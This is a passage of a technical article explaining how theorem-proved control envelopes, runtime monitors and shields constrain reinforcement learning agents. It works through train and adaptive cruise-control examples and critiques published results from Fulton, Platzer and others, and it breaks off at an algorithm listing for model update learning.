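# Theorem provers and formal verification as constraints on reinforcement learning: what has been proved and what remains unverified

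## What a safety proof can say about a learning controller

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action, and receives a numerical reward and the next state. Its rule for picking actions is called a policy, which in current systems is often a neural network. In formal verification, an older discipline, engineers prove mathematically that a program or machine design has some property, for example that a train controller never lets the train run past its stopping point. Researchers have tried to combine the two to get systems that can learn to handle unplanned situations and have properties proved even for untested cases.

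A proof, however, is always about a mathematical object. The plant is the physical system under control, together with its surroundings. The model is the mathematical description of the plant, and a model deviation is any plant behaviour that the model does not allow. A proof's value for a real car depends on which mathematical object the proof is about and how closely the car resembles it.

### Why rewards and tests give no guarantee

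Reinforcement learning is usually set in a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P that gives a probability distribution over next states for each state and action, a reward function R, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …, where Rᵢ is the reward at step i. In the most common variant, as *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the agent starts without P and R and samples both by acting. It therefore has to explore by trying actions whose results it has not yet seen. On a physical machine some of those actions are dangerous, so a safety method has to work both during and after training.

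A designer can add a crash penalty to the reward, but the agent maximises average reward. Suppose a crash subtracts 100 points, and a bolder driving style gains one point per trip but causes one extra crash in a thousand trips. The extra crashes reduce the average by only 0.1 points per trip, so the bolder style still earns more reward. A larger penalty lowers the crash rate at which the bolder style stops earning more, but not to zero. An agent that learns only from experience also has to crash to learn about the penalty.

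Testing a finished policy can miss many unsafe actions, as Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) show in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*. They trained a small network, with two layers of 16 neurons, to drive in a single lane in a highway simulator. During training, other cars began an emergency brake with 15% probability in each control round, so that the agent would often meet the worst case. In 1,000 test runs from random starts with a hard-braking car ahead, the network never crashed. A verifier then searched the whole space of inputs covered by the specification and returned 11,059 regions in which the network picks an unsafe action. Simulations started from sample points in those regions produced 8,713 crashes with a braking car ahead and 4,852 in the simulator's ordinary traffic.

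### Hybrid programs and invariants

Proving something about a moving machine requires a language that can describe both program steps and physics. Hybrid programs do this by combining discrete control decisions with differential equations.

| Program | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `x := e` | set x to the value of e |
| `x := *` | set x to any real number |
| `?Q` | go on if Q is true, otherwise abandon this run |
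| `x′ = f(x) & Q` | let x follow the differential equation for any length of time during which Q stays true |
| `α ∪ β` | run either α or β |
| `α; β` | run α, then β |
| `α*` | run α any number of times, including zero |

Several of these constructs deliberately leave choices open. A controller written with `∪` or `x := *` stands for a family of controllers, and a proof about it covers every way of making those choices. A control envelope is a controller that allows several actions in each state, all of them proved safe for the model. The same constructs can represent disturbances. Fulton and Platzer argue in *Safe AI for CPS* (2018) that a safety analysis should consider every possible disturbance, regardless of its probability, because a disturbance with a probability of 5% may occur at some point on a long drive. If it has that chance independently in each control cycle, the probability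 that it occurs at least once in a hundred cycles is above 99%.

Differential dynamic logic, dL for short, is the logic in which one states and proves properties of hybrid programs, and KeYmaera X is its theorem prover, that is, software that builds or checks a logical proof step by step. The formula [α]φ is true in a state if φ holds after every possible run of α from there. Its counterpart ⟨α⟩φ is true if φ holds after at least one run. Safety theorems about controllers nearly always have this shape:

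`Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe`

If the machine starts in a state that satisfies Init, Safe holds after any number of cycles in which the controller runs and then the plant runs. The theorem therefore covers a trip of any length, which is an advantage over methods that compute the reachable states for some number of seconds ahead.

The proof covers infinitely many repetitions by induction, which requires an invariant. This is a condition Inv with three properties: Init implies Inv, Inv implies Safe, and if Inv holds before one run of `Ctrl; Plant`, it also holds after that run. Inv therefore holds after every cycle, and so does Safe. Finding a suitable Inv usually requires human insight.

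### A train that must stop in time

Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with a train at position x and speed v. The end of its movement authority, e, is the point up to which the network's scheduler has cleared the track ahead. At least once every T seconds, the controller chooses between accelerating at rate A and braking at rate B.

```
Init:   A > 0, B > 0, T > 0  and  x + v²/(2B) ≤ e
Ctrl:   (a := −B)  ∪  (?(x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e); a := A)
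Plant:  t := 0; {x′ = v, v′ = a, t′ = 1  &  t ≤ T and v ≥ 0}
Safe:   x ≤ e
```

The controller's only safeguard is the test before `a := A`. The test starts with the train's present position, x, and adds vT, the distance the train covers in one cycle at its present speed, and AT²/2, the extra distance it gains by accelerating. It then adds (v + AT)²/(2B), the distance the train needs to stop from v + AT, its speed at the end of the cycle. If the total is at most e, the train can accelerate for a full cycle, start braking at the next opportunity, and still halt in time.

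If A = 1 m/s², B = 2 m/s², T = 1 s, v = 10 m/s and e = 100 m, a train that accelerates covers 10 + 0.5 = 10.5 m in the next second, reaches 11 m/s, and then needs 121/4 = 30.25 m to stop. The total is 40.75 m, so the controller may accelerate as long as x is at most 59.25 m. If it accelerated at x = 60 m, the train would overrun by 0.75 m.

The controller can brake without a test because braking preserves the invariant. Feng and colleagues use Init itself as the invariant, x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, which means that the train would stop in time if it braked from now on. After t seconds of braking, the position is x + vt − Bt²/2 and the remaining stopping distance is (v − Bt)²/(2B), which multiplies out to v²/(2B) − vt + Bt²/2. These add up to x + v²/(2B), the same sum as before braking, so the invariant still holds if it held at the start. When the train accelerates, the sum grows throughout the cycle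 and is largest after the full T seconds, which is the value that the test compares with e. Finally, the invariant implies x ≤ e because v²/(2B) is never negative, which completes the proof.

At 10 m/s the invariant holds up to x = 75 m. Between 59.25 m and 75 m the envelope therefore allows only braking, and beyond 75 m the theorem does not apply, because even full braking would not stop the train in time. The envelope is this strict partly because the model's controller has only two actions and cannot coast. A train coasting from 60 m would be at 70 m a second later and would need another 25 m to stop, which is safe. Feng and colleagues also give a version with a continuous choice of acceleration, as part of their work on shields that estimate unknown quantities while the train runs.

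### From the proof to checks on the running machine

The controller on board is compiled code or a network, and nobody has proved anything about it yet. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) connects the proved model to this controller through formulas that a computer derives from the model and evaluates while the machine operates.

The check has to relate the state before a step to the state after it. Checking Safe alone is not enough, because a train at 76 m moving at 10 m/s satisfies x ≤ 100 but will overrun regardless. Checking the invariant only in the current state is not enough either, because it holds at 60 m, but one second of acceleration breaks it. ModelPlex therefore writes x for a value before a step and x⁺ for the value after it. It starts from a dL formula of the form ⟨α⟩(x = x⁺), which is true when some run of the model leads from the earlier values to the later ones. It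 then applies proof rules until only plain arithmetic remains. The prover removes the conditions it can show always hold, and the rest form the monitor.

Applying this to the controller alone gives the controller monitor, a formula that is true if the proposed action lies inside the control envelope. For the train, the formula is x⁺ = x and v⁺ = v, and either a⁺ = −B, or a⁺ = A and the acceleration test holds. A shield is software that evaluates such a formula for each action the agent proposes, and blocks or replaces the ones that fail. The shield allows the agent to accelerate at 58 m, but at 60 m it replaces acceleration with the fallback action, which has been proved safe for the model.

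The proof also provides the fallback. Besides the three conditions on the invariant, one proves Inv → ⟨Ctrl⟩ true, which means that in every state that satisfies the invariant, the controller has at least one way to pass its own tests. Feng and colleagues show that a program can compute such an action, though in practice the person doing the proof has to identify one anyway. For the train, that action is braking at full force. The time needed to evaluate a monitor grows in proportion to the length of the formula. Deciding whether such a formula holds for all values can take doubly exponential time, but that work is done before the machine moves. Rounding errors could make a comparison wrong, so Mitsch and Platzer compute with intervals that are certain to contain the true value, which makes the monitor slightly stricter.

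The physics needs a separate test, the model monitor, which is a formula that is true if the last observed change of state is one the model allows. For the train it requires x⁺ = x + vt + at²/2 and v⁺ = v + at, with the elapsed time t between 0 and T and the speed never negative. Writing such formulas by hand is riskier than it looks. Mitsch and Platzer mention that it is tempting to read `t := 0` in the model as requiring the clock to show zero afterwards, although the clock has been running since that reset.

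Suppose wet rails cut the train's real deceleration from 2 to 1.5 m/s². The agent accelerates at 59.25 m, as the envelope permits, and a second later it is at 69.75 m, moving at 11 m/s. It then brakes. The model predicts a speed of 9 m/s after one more second, but the sensors measure 9.5, so the model monitor's check fails. The fallback action is to brake, which the train is already doing, and it stops at about 110 m. A shield can discard a bad control choice before it reaches the actuators, but a deviation of the plant can be detected only through its physical effects. The theorems in Mitsch and Platzer's *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) account for this difference.

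For this reason, the 2016 guarantee assumes a known bound on how far the plant can deviate from the model. ModelPlex adds a prediction monitor, which tests each proposed action against a plant model that includes disturbances up to that bound. If the designers had allowed for braking as weak as 1.5 m/s², the train would have had to stop accelerating at about 49 m and would have halted in time. Even in good weather, the model needs some allowance for clock drift and sensor noise, because a monitor for an exact model would trigger the fallback far too often.

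### Four objects of proof

People call learning systems "verified" based on proofs about different things: a model with its control envelope, an agent acting behind a shield, a learned policy without a shield, or a learning algorithm.

The train theorem covers a model and its control envelope, and involves no learning. In their slides for *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer remark that such a result establishes "what is safe", not "what is useful". For example, a train that brakes forever satisfies the theorem.

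If an agent can choose any action that the controller monitor accepts, but no others, the theorem also holds for the agent, however little it has learned. Fulton and Platzer state that for their version, justified speculative control, the differential equations must describe the environment accurately. The network inside the shield can perform very badly on its own. Before training the network described above, Prebet and colleagues trained one in the simulator's default traffic, where cars ahead rarely brake hard. It crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs when the car ahead braked hard and its own brakes were at their guaranteed minimum. Behind a shield derived from the proved highway model, it crashed in none, and its average reward rose from 5.44 to 16.47.

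The 1,000 clean runs are good experimental evidence of safety, but they don't prove it. The theorem guarantees safety only where the plant matches the model, and the simulator differed from the dL model so much that a full model monitor would have deactivated the shield in most states. Prebet and colleagues therefore replaced the monitor with a weaker check, which tests only whether the current state lies inside the invariant.

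If the policy itself is proved safe, it needs no shield. For the train, the proof would have to show that the acceleration test holds whenever the network chooses "accelerate" in a state with x + v²/(2B) ≤ e. At 10 m/s the network would then never choose to accelerate between 59.25 m and 75 m. A network with this property chooses only actions the envelope allows, so the envelope's theorem applies to it. Prebet and colleagues attempted such a proof for both highway networks and got lists of counterexamples instead. Their condition contains squared speeds, which most network verifiers do not accept, so they used NCubeV, a tool built for polynomial conditions.

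The counterexamples also exposed faults in the simulator. In 40 of the simulations with a braking car ahead and 181 with ordinary traffic, the car crashed even when it braked as hard as it could, which the theorem rules out. The simulator's coarse time step caused these crashes. They vanished with a finer time step, while nearly all of the crashes caused by the network remained. The simulator's default "brake" command was also a problem. It lowers a target speed by one notch, so a car doing 10 m/s with a target of 20 responds to "brake" by speeding up to 15. A proof based on the written specification doesn't apply to such a car, so the researchers had to train networks with a direct brake command before they could begin.

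The remaining object is the learning algorithm, taken apart from any particular policy or machine. Zhang (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, used the theorem prover Lean to prove that two classic algorithms converge. One of them, Q-learning, keeps a table of estimates q(s, a) of the discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step it changes one entry:

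`q(s, a) ← q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max q(s⁺, b) − q(s, a))`

Here r is the reward received, s⁺ is the next state, the maximum is over all actions b, and α is the step size. The theorem is that the table converges with probability 1 to the values of an optimal policy. It requires finitely many states and actions, a fixed policy for choosing actions during learning, and step sizes 1/(t + 2)^ν with ν between 2/3 and 1. The chain of state–action pairs must also be irreducible, so that the agent can get from any pair to any other, and aperiodic, so that the possible numbers of steps between visits to the same pair have no common divisor greater than 1. The companion theorem covers linear temporal-difference learning, which estimates the value of a given policy as a weighted sum of features, and it additionally requires the features to be linearly independent.

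Zhang undertook the project because published convergence proofs in this field have contained serious errors. He cites a peer-reviewed 2012 paper whose erratum withdraws one major result. His proof tracks a measure of the distance to the limit and shows that it shrinks on average at each stage, apart from an error of the order of the squared step size. It then applies a theorem of Robbins and Siegmund about such sequences. One equation about conditional expectations, obvious to a human reader, took about 1,000 lines, a tenth of the project. Earlier work in the provers Coq and Isabelle had mostly covered dynamic programming, where the algorithm involves no randomness. Policy-gradient methods and Q-learning with a policy that changes as it learns have not yet been formalised, and most neural network controllers are trained with methods from those two families.

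A proof that a learning algorithm converges does not show that the agent is safe. The limit is the best policy for the reward as written, which can be unsafe, as the bold driver above shows. The theorem also sets no bound on what the agent does after any finite number of steps. The most serious problem is the irreducibility assumption, under which the agent keeps returning to every state–action pair, including the dangerous ones. The theorem as stated therefore does not cover an agent that a shield keeps away from some state–action pairs, or one that can crash and never move again. *TorchLean* (2026) formalizes the environment itself in Lean, with definitions of Markov decision processes and a small grid world on which all the calculations take place inside the prover. For a trajectory from an external simulator, Lean checks only the form of the record, so the simulator's physics remains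 unexamined.

### Theorem provers, model checkers and network verifiers

A theorem prover can handle statements that cover infinitely many states and leave parameters as symbols. For example, the train theorem holds for all positive A, B and T. Fulton and Platzer note that the validity of such formulas is undecidable in general, so a person has to guide the proof, but the part of the prover that one must trust can be small. The KeYmaera X project reports that its core, which contains all the reasoning on which soundness depends, is about 2,000 lines of code. Mitsch (2021) describes how the features that make the prover usable sit outside that core, where a mistake cannot produce a false theorem. One must still trust that the rules of dL are sound, that the core implements them correctly, and that the real arithmetic is right. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification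 and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) mentions that KeYmaera X uses the Wolfram Engine, a separate product, for this arithmetic. In the highway proof for a car driving behind another, arithmetic took 8.2 of the 14.7 seconds.

A model checker takes a finite model and automatically determines whether it has a given property by computing over its states. For a train, someone must first divide position and speed into finitely many cells, and the user has to trust that division as well as the checker's code. The output may be a table of the safe actions in each state. Feng and colleagues point out that such a table applies to only one model, and that computing tables in advance for every model that might be needed worsens an already hard scaling problem. Some researchers want model checkers to produce evidence that a simpler program can check, and *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected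 Rewards in MDPs* (2025) addresses this for Markov decision processes.

A neural network verifier takes a trained network, a region of inputs and a condition on the outputs, and proves or refutes that the condition holds throughout the region. It does not model how the controlled system moves, so something else, such as the invariant and monitor of a dL proof, must connect its result to safety. Verifiers are large programs tuned for speed, and *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) argues that verifying a mature one directly would be close to infeasible. It recommends having the verifier produce a proof that a small separate checker examines, so that trust in the result depends on the checker. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) reports that the checker inside Marabou, a widely known verifier, is a C++ program that computes in floating point, though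 a formally verified checker now exists. The proofs are also enormous, and the method in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) shortens them by 37% to 82% on average. In *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine*, Davis, Sha and colleagues (2026) verified one component of a verifier directly, using the verification language Dafny to prove that the part of VERAPAK that splits up the input region is correct and always finishes.

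Even a correct verifier may analyse a network slightly different from the deployed one. Verifiers bound the output under exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds at every operation, and the result depends on the precision and the order of the sums. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks that detect such features of the machine they run on and change their behaviour in response. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such a network, but a buyer who receives a network and its proof from someone else cannot rule out that it behaves this way.

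## Cruise control: a learner restricted to proved actions

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018), Fulton and Platzer turned a KeYmaera X proof into a shield for a learning agent. Feng and colleagues later built on this idea. The 2018 method, justified speculative control, uses both ModelPlex monitors. While the model monitor holds, the agent may choose only actions that pass the controller monitor. When the model monitor fails, the agent may choose any action, which Fulton and Platzer call speculation. They consider it justified because a proof about the model is no longer a reason to restrict the agent once the model has turned out to be wrong. At the same conference, Alshiekh and colleagues presented shields based on temporal logic, which, as Fulton and Platzer point out, cannot express differential equations.

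### Two cars, one gap

The test case is adaptive cruise control, in which a car adjusts its speed to the car ahead and must never hit it. The model's two main variables are the gap r between the cars and its rate of change w, which is negative when the gap is shrinking.

```
Init:   A > 0, B > 0, T > 0, r ≥ 0  and  r ≥ w²/(2A)
Ctrl:   (a := A)
        ∪ (?(r + wT − BT²/2 − (w − BT)²/(2A) ≥ 0); a := −B)
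        ∪ (?(w = 0); a := 0)
Plant:  c := 0; {r′ = w, w′ = a, c′ = 1  &  c ≤ T}
Safe:   r ≥ 0
```

Here a is the relative acceleration. Setting it to A pushes the cars apart, which means the follower brakes, and the controller may do this at any time. Setting it to −B brings the cars together, and the controller may do this only if a test passes. The paper's prose reverses these labels and calls B the braking force. Its printed formula also omits the command `c := 0`, which resets the clock. Without it, all control cycles together could last no longer than T seconds. The car model in *Safe AI for CPS* resets its clock every cycle.

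The test before `a := −B` is the train's acceleration test in relative coordinates, with A and B swapped. If the follower is closing in at 10 m/s, can open the gap at 2 m/s² and close it at 1 m/s², and decides once a second, it may speed up only if the gap is at least 40.75 m, the same distance the train needed to the end of its movement authority. The theorem does not apply if the gap is below 25 m.

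The invariant r ≥ w²/(2A) holds exactly when the slack r − w²/(2A) is nonnegative. Under `a := A` the slack stays constant, because the gap and the stopping distance change by the same amount. Under `a := −B` it changes at the rate w(1 + B/A), so it grows while the cars move apart and shrinks while they approach. Since w only falls during such a cycle, the slack cannot fall and then rise, so its lowest value is at the start or the end. The invariant ensures that the slack is nonnegative at the start, and the test ensures that it still is at the end. Under `a := 0` the relative speed is zero and nothing changes.

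Relative coordinates keep the table of states small, and Fulton and Platzer expect them to make the cars more likely to return to a modelled state after a disturbance. But they also restrict how the car ahead can behave, because the model requires the relative acceleration, the leader's minus the follower's, to be exactly A, −B or 0 throughout each cycle. If the follower brakes at 2 m/s² and the leader at 3 m/s², the relative acceleration is −1 m/s², but the model predicts +2 m/s². A leader that brakes hard, which is the main danger in cruise control, therefore departs from the model unless the follower can always out-brake it by A.

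The envelope is also stricter than safety requires. The follower may hold its relative speed only when w is exactly zero. With a gap of 200 m and a closing speed of 0.1 m/s, it must speed up or brake, even though it could hold that closing speed for over half an hour without a collision.

### The algorithm line by line

```
1   prev := curr := init;  last := "do nothing"
2   while not done(curr):
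3       if MM(prev, last, curr):
4           u := choose({a : CM(a, curr)})
5       else:
6           u := choose(all actions)
7       prev := curr
8       curr := E(u, prev)
9       last := u
10      update(prev, u, curr)
```

MM is the model monitor, CM is the controller monitor, and E is the environment, which can be a simulator or a real car. The learning algorithm supplies the functions `choose` and `update`. In Q-learning, `choose` uses the table to pick an action, and `update` changes one entry in the table. The rest of the loop doesn't depend on how the agent learns, so the same loop works with a neural network.

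Line 1 sets the previous and current states to the same value, which the model monitor accepts as a transition in which nothing happened, so the first action has to pass the controller monitor. After that, line 3 checks whether the latest change of state fits the model, given the action that preceded it. If it does, line 4 removes every action that the controller monitor rejects, and the agent chooses from the rest. Otherwise, line 6 lets the agent choose from the full list of actions. Lines 7 to 10 carry out the action, record it and let the agent learn from the result.

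The published listing omits line 9, so its model monitor would compare every transition with the initial "do nothing" action. This error does not affect the theorem, because the theorem's formal definition tests the action the agent actually took.

Line 4 needs at least one action to choose from. The listing assumes there always is one, and the formal version ends the run if there isn't. The cruise control model always has an available action because `a := A` has no test.

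### Theorem 1 and the accuracy condition

The theorem concerns what Fulton and Platzer call a learning process: a sequence of states sᵢ, a sequence of actions uᵢ and a sequence of learned tables or networks Lᵢ, produced by the loop above from a start that satisfies Init. They write u(s) for the state immediately after the controller has set action u, before anything has moved. The notation ⟦α⟧ stands for the set of all pairs of states such that some run of program α leads from the first to the second. An environment E is "accurately modeled" if, for every state s and every action u,

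`(s, u(s)) ∈ ⟦Ctrl⟧  implies  (u(s), E(s, u)) ∈ ⟦Plant⟧`

The condition requires that whenever the model's controller could have taken an action, the environment responds in a way that the differential equations allow. It doesn't restrict what happens after forbidden actions, but it covers every state, including those the agent never visits. No amount of driving can therefore establish the condition, although a single transition can refute it.

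Theorem 1 states that if `Init → [(Ctrl; Plant)*] Safe` is valid, every state uᵢ(sᵢ) of the learning process satisfies Safe. This would be false without the accuracy condition, which appears in the theorem's title and in the sentence after the theorem but not in the formal statement.

The proof shows by induction on the number of steps that the invariant holds in sᵢ and that the model monitor accepts the latest transition. Both claims are true at the start. Suppose both hold at step i. Because the model monitor accepted the latest transition, the agent had to pick an action that passes the controller monitor, so (sᵢ, uᵢ(sᵢ)) is in ⟦Ctrl⟧. The environment's response is in ⟦Plant⟧ by the accuracy condition. The step from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁ is therefore a run of `Ctrl; Plant`, which preserves the invariant. The model monitor accepts this step because the model allows it, so both claims hold at step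 i+1. The proof does not use L, so it holds whatever the agent has learned.

The last step of the induction requires the model monitor to accept every transition the model allows. Fulton and Platzer note that some ways of deriving monitors produce conservative ones, which sometimes raise false alarms. In ModelPlex, a false alarm only reduces performance, because the fallback action takes over. In justified speculative control, it lifts the restriction on the agent in a state where the model was right, so the agent can pick an action that the proof excludes. ModelPlex's interval arithmetic also makes each monitor slightly stricter. For the cruise control model, one can solve the differential equations and derive an exact formula for the monitor, but a computer still has to evaluate it on rounded numbers.

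Fulton and Platzer also assume that the agent observes the whole state directly. If the sensor's reading of the gap is off by two metres, the theorem no longer applies, just as it wouldn't if the gap itself suddenly jumped by two metres.

### Taking the policy out of the loop

Theorem 1 covers an agent inside the loop, with both monitors running. Engineers usually want to stop training eventually and install the resulting policy. According to Fulton and Platzer, the guarantee extends to an extracted policy "if a known-safe fallback policy is provided".

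The learned policy alone is not enough. Suppose all entries of the Q-table start at 0, and the agent loses a point in each cycle in which it is too far behind the leader. In a state near the edge of the envelope, the controller monitor lets the agent do nothing but brake, so the entry for braking drops below zero. The agent never tries speeding up there, so that entry stays at 0. Without the monitor, a policy that picks the largest entry will speed up in that state. States that the agent never reached in training have the same problem, because all their entries still have the starting value.

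The fallback supplies an action wherever training gives no proved one. For the cruise control model, it can be as simple as `a := A` in every state. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer write that the theorem implies that extracted policies are safe. They do not repeat the condition about the fallback, although that condition matters to anyone deploying such a policy.

### What the Q-learning experiments found

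Fulton and Platzer tested the method with ordinary Q-learning on a coarse grid of gaps and relative speeds. They trained one agent inside the loop and one without monitors, for 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps. They ran each extracted policy from every start state except those from which even full braking would end in a crash. Each row of their results adds up to 12,848 start states per agent. A run could end in a crash, or the follower could fall so far behind that it lost track of the leader. The remaining runs count as steady.

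In a second experiment, they deliberately broke the accuracy condition. With 5% probability, the simulator moved the cars two units closer together, which the model does not allow.

| Environment | Training steps | Shielded: crash | Shielded: fell behind | Shielded: steady | Plain: crash | Plain: fell behind | Plain: steady |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | 1,000 | 0 | 12,559 | 289 | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
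| As modelled | 10,000 | 0 | 12,538 | 310 | 10,462 | 2,291 | 95 |
| As modelled | 100,000 | 0 | 12,375 | 473 | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| 5% position errors | 1,000 | 3 | 12,539 | 306 | 10,950 | 1,745 | 153 |
| 5% position errors | 10,000 | 7 | 12,502 | 339 | 10,546 | 2,215 | 87 |
| 5% position errors | 100,000 | 5 | 12,359 | 484 | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The theorem predicts the zeros in the modelled environment. Fulton and Platzer also report that the shielded agent never entered an unsafe state during training, whereas plain Q-learning produced a policy that crashes from more than 80% of the start states.

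The paper also says that the shielded agent had "significantly fewer fall-behind states and more steady states", and concludes that it learns more efficiently. Its table supports only the claim about steady states. The shielded agent fell behind from about 12,500 start states, compared with about 2,200 for the plain agent. Shielding led to roughly 10,500 fewer crashes, but an increase in falling behind offset at least 96% of that net reduction. After 100,000 steps, the shielded policy followed the leader properly from only 3.7% of the start states.

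The efficiency claim looks even weaker when crashes are excluded. Among the start states that did not lead to a crash, the shielded agent drove steadily from 2.2%, 2.4% and 3.7% after the three lengths of training, and the plain agent from 1.9%, 4.0% and 3.1%. The comparison is rough because the two groups of start states differ, but it gives little sign that the shield helped the agent learn to follow. The plain agent is also a weak baseline, since a hundred times more training reduced its crashes only from 82.8% to 81.7% of start states. Fulton and Platzer call the experiments preliminary.

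The envelope may be part of the trouble. It always allows the follower to drop back, but allows it to close in only if a test is passed, and to hold a constant relative speed only when that speed is exactly zero. An agent that explores at random among these actions will drift away from the leader.

With position errors, the shielded policies crashed from 3, 7 and 5 start states. Theorem 1 does not apply here, so these low numbers are only an experimental result. Fulton and Platzer attribute all the crashes to "actuator faults", presumably the injected jumps. The numbers are probably low because the policy falls behind from nearly every start state, and a car far behind its leader can absorb a jump of two units. A policy that followed closely and efficiently would have less room, and the experiment does not show how often it would crash.

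In a further experiment, described in Platzer's slides on the method, a real-valued version of the model monitor serves as a reward signal while the agent speculates. An agent outside the modelled states receives more reward the closer it gets to them. For a formula that requires w⁺ = w + at, the size of the difference between the two sides can serve as the measure of distance. The table gives the number of start states that led to a crash under the original method and under this variant.

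| Probability of a position error | Original | Rewarded for returning to modelled states |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 2 |
| 25% | 18 | 16 |
| 50% | 41 | 34 |

Fulton and Platzer interpret this as equal performance under small disturbances and an advantage for the variant under larger ones. The evidence for an advantage is weak. If crashes were independent random events, the difference of 7 between 41 and 34 crashes would have a standard error of about 9. Their conference slides give 24 instead of 34 for the last entry, which would make the difference about twice its standard error. Fulton and Platzer do not report repeated training runs, which would settle whether the effect is real.

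### Weak brakes

The injected errors were sudden jumps in position, which the model monitor detects at the next reading. A permanent fault that has no effect until the agent takes a particular action is harder to deal with. The train on wet rails has such a fault. It has to stop by 100 m but brakes at 1.5 m/s² instead of the modelled 2. This one error in the model matters because, as Feng and colleagues point out, a shield of this kind needs an accurate model of everything relevant to safety.

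As before, the agent accelerates at the last position where the controller monitor permits it and brakes from the next cycle on.

| Time | Position | Speed | Model monitor | Where the train would stop if it braked from now on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 59.25 m | 10 m/s | holds | 92.6 m |
| 1 s | 69.75 m | 11 m/s | holds | 110.1 m |
| 2 s | 80.00 m | 9.5 m/s | fails; the model predicts 79.75 m and 9 m/s | 110.1 m |

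A train that starts braking at position x and speed v stops at x + v²/(2 · 1.5). When the decision was made, the train could still have stopped with more than 7 m to spare. That stops being possible about 0.44 s into the cycle, when 59.25 + 10t + t²/2 + (10 + t)²/3 reaches 100. Throughout that second the engine accelerates the train at 1 m/s², as the model predicts, so the model monitor detects no deviation. The first braking reading comes at 2 s, more than one and a half seconds after the last moment when braking could have stopped the train in time. By then the train would need to brake at about 2.26 m/s², which is more than the model assumes it can.

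Running the monitor ten times as often would not help, because the fault can't be detected until the brakes engage. Whether the monitor notices the fault at all also depends on the sensors. After one second of weak braking, the train is only 25 cm further along than it should be. The sample check in Platzer's slides compares only position readings and tests whether the model could have produced the new position after some length of time. Braking as modelled for 1.03 s would produce the train's position, so a monitor that allows for a little clock drift would accept it. Only the speed reading clearly reveals the fault.

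Detecting a deviation and recovering from it are therefore separate problems, and Mitsch and Platzer prove separate theorems about them. Their theorem on model monitors is about detection. If the machine started in a state that satisfies Init, and the monitor has held for every transition so far, then the current state is safe. This is true of the train at 1 s, when it is at 69.75 m and has not overrun anything. The theorem does not guarantee that the next transition will be safe, and once a transition violates the monitor, the theorem no longer guarantees that the current state is safe.

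Recovery requires a known bound on deviations, which the prediction monitor assumes. Mitsch and Platzer proved that if this monitor accepts an action, every state the disturbed plant can reach before the next check still satisfies the invariant. Without this bound, they promise only that the fail-safe action will start as early as possible, as a "best-effort mitigation".

Even with a bound, this theorem covers only one cycle ahead, and an invariant that assumes good brakes is of limited use when the brakes are bad. At 75 m and 10 m/s, the train satisfies x + v²/(2 · 2) ≤ 100 exactly, but on wet rails it would run on to 108 m. The invariant itself therefore has to account for a lasting fault. The car model in *Safe AI for CPS* does this by adding a disturbance d, with known limits, to the acceleration in every cycle and computing the test for the worst value. If d for the train can be as large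 as 0.5 m/s², the train may gain speed at up to 1.5 m/s² and brake at as little as 1.5 m/s². At 10 m/s, the controller then has to stop accelerating at about 45 m, some 14 m earlier than before. The wet rails are then no longer a deviation, so the theorem covers them.

### Is speculation the right response?

When the model monitor fails at 2 s, ModelPlex applies the fallback, so the train brakes and stops at 110 m. Justified speculative control instead lets the agent choose any action, including another second of acceleration, which would take the train to 90 m and 10.5 m/s. From there it could not stop before about 127 m.

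The argument for letting the agent choose is that the proved action can be harmful when the model is wrong. In an example from Fulton and Platzer's slides, the model leaves out an obstacle, and the action that is safe in the model leads to a collision that another action might have avoided. The argument against is that many deviations are small and don't change how the actions rank. On wet rails, the model is wrong about how well the brakes work, but braking is still the best action. A failed monitor check does not show which situation the machine is in, and an agent without experience of either can only guess. The case for speculation is therefore strongest in a simulator, where a bad guess does no harm and the agent can learn from it.

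The reward for returning to modelled states can make the train less safe on wet rails. In *Safe AI for CPS*, Fulton and Platzer say it rewards the agent for reducing the error between the model's prediction and the sensor readings. That error is 0.5 m/s after a second of braking, but zero when the train accelerates, because the engine works as modelled. An agent that follows this signal would learn to accelerate towards the end of the track. Their experiments could not reveal the problem because the simulator moved the cars with the same probability whatever the agent did.

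The algorithm also keeps no record of past failures, since line 3 checks only the latest transition. If the train had braked briefly at the start of the trip, the monitor would have failed with nearly 100 m of track left. After one second of normal acceleration, it would hold again, and the controller monitor would again use a braking rate of 2 m/s². The agent could then still accelerate at 59.25 m unless it had learned to be more careful. Fulton and Platzer's next method, model update learning, permanently discards any model that an observation has contradicted.

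## Cruise control with several candidate models

Engineers may not know how well a train will brake on a given day, but they can often list the possibilities, such as dry, wet and icy rails. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) presents model update learning, which starts with a finite set of models for such possibilities, each with its own KeYmaera X proof, controller monitor and model monitor. The agent may take only actions that every model in the set allows, and it permanently deletes a model when an observation contradicts it. Justified speculative control, by contrast, uses a single model and stops restricting the agent's actions when that model fails.

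### The algorithm on a train with unknown brakes

```
1   prev := curr := init;  act := none
2   while not done(curr):
3       if act ≠ none:
4           M := {m in M : MM_m(prev, act, curr)}
5       avail := {a : CM_m(a, curr) for every m in M}
6       act := choose(avail)
7       prev := curr
8       (curr, reward) := env(curr, act)
9       update(prev, act, curr, reward)
```

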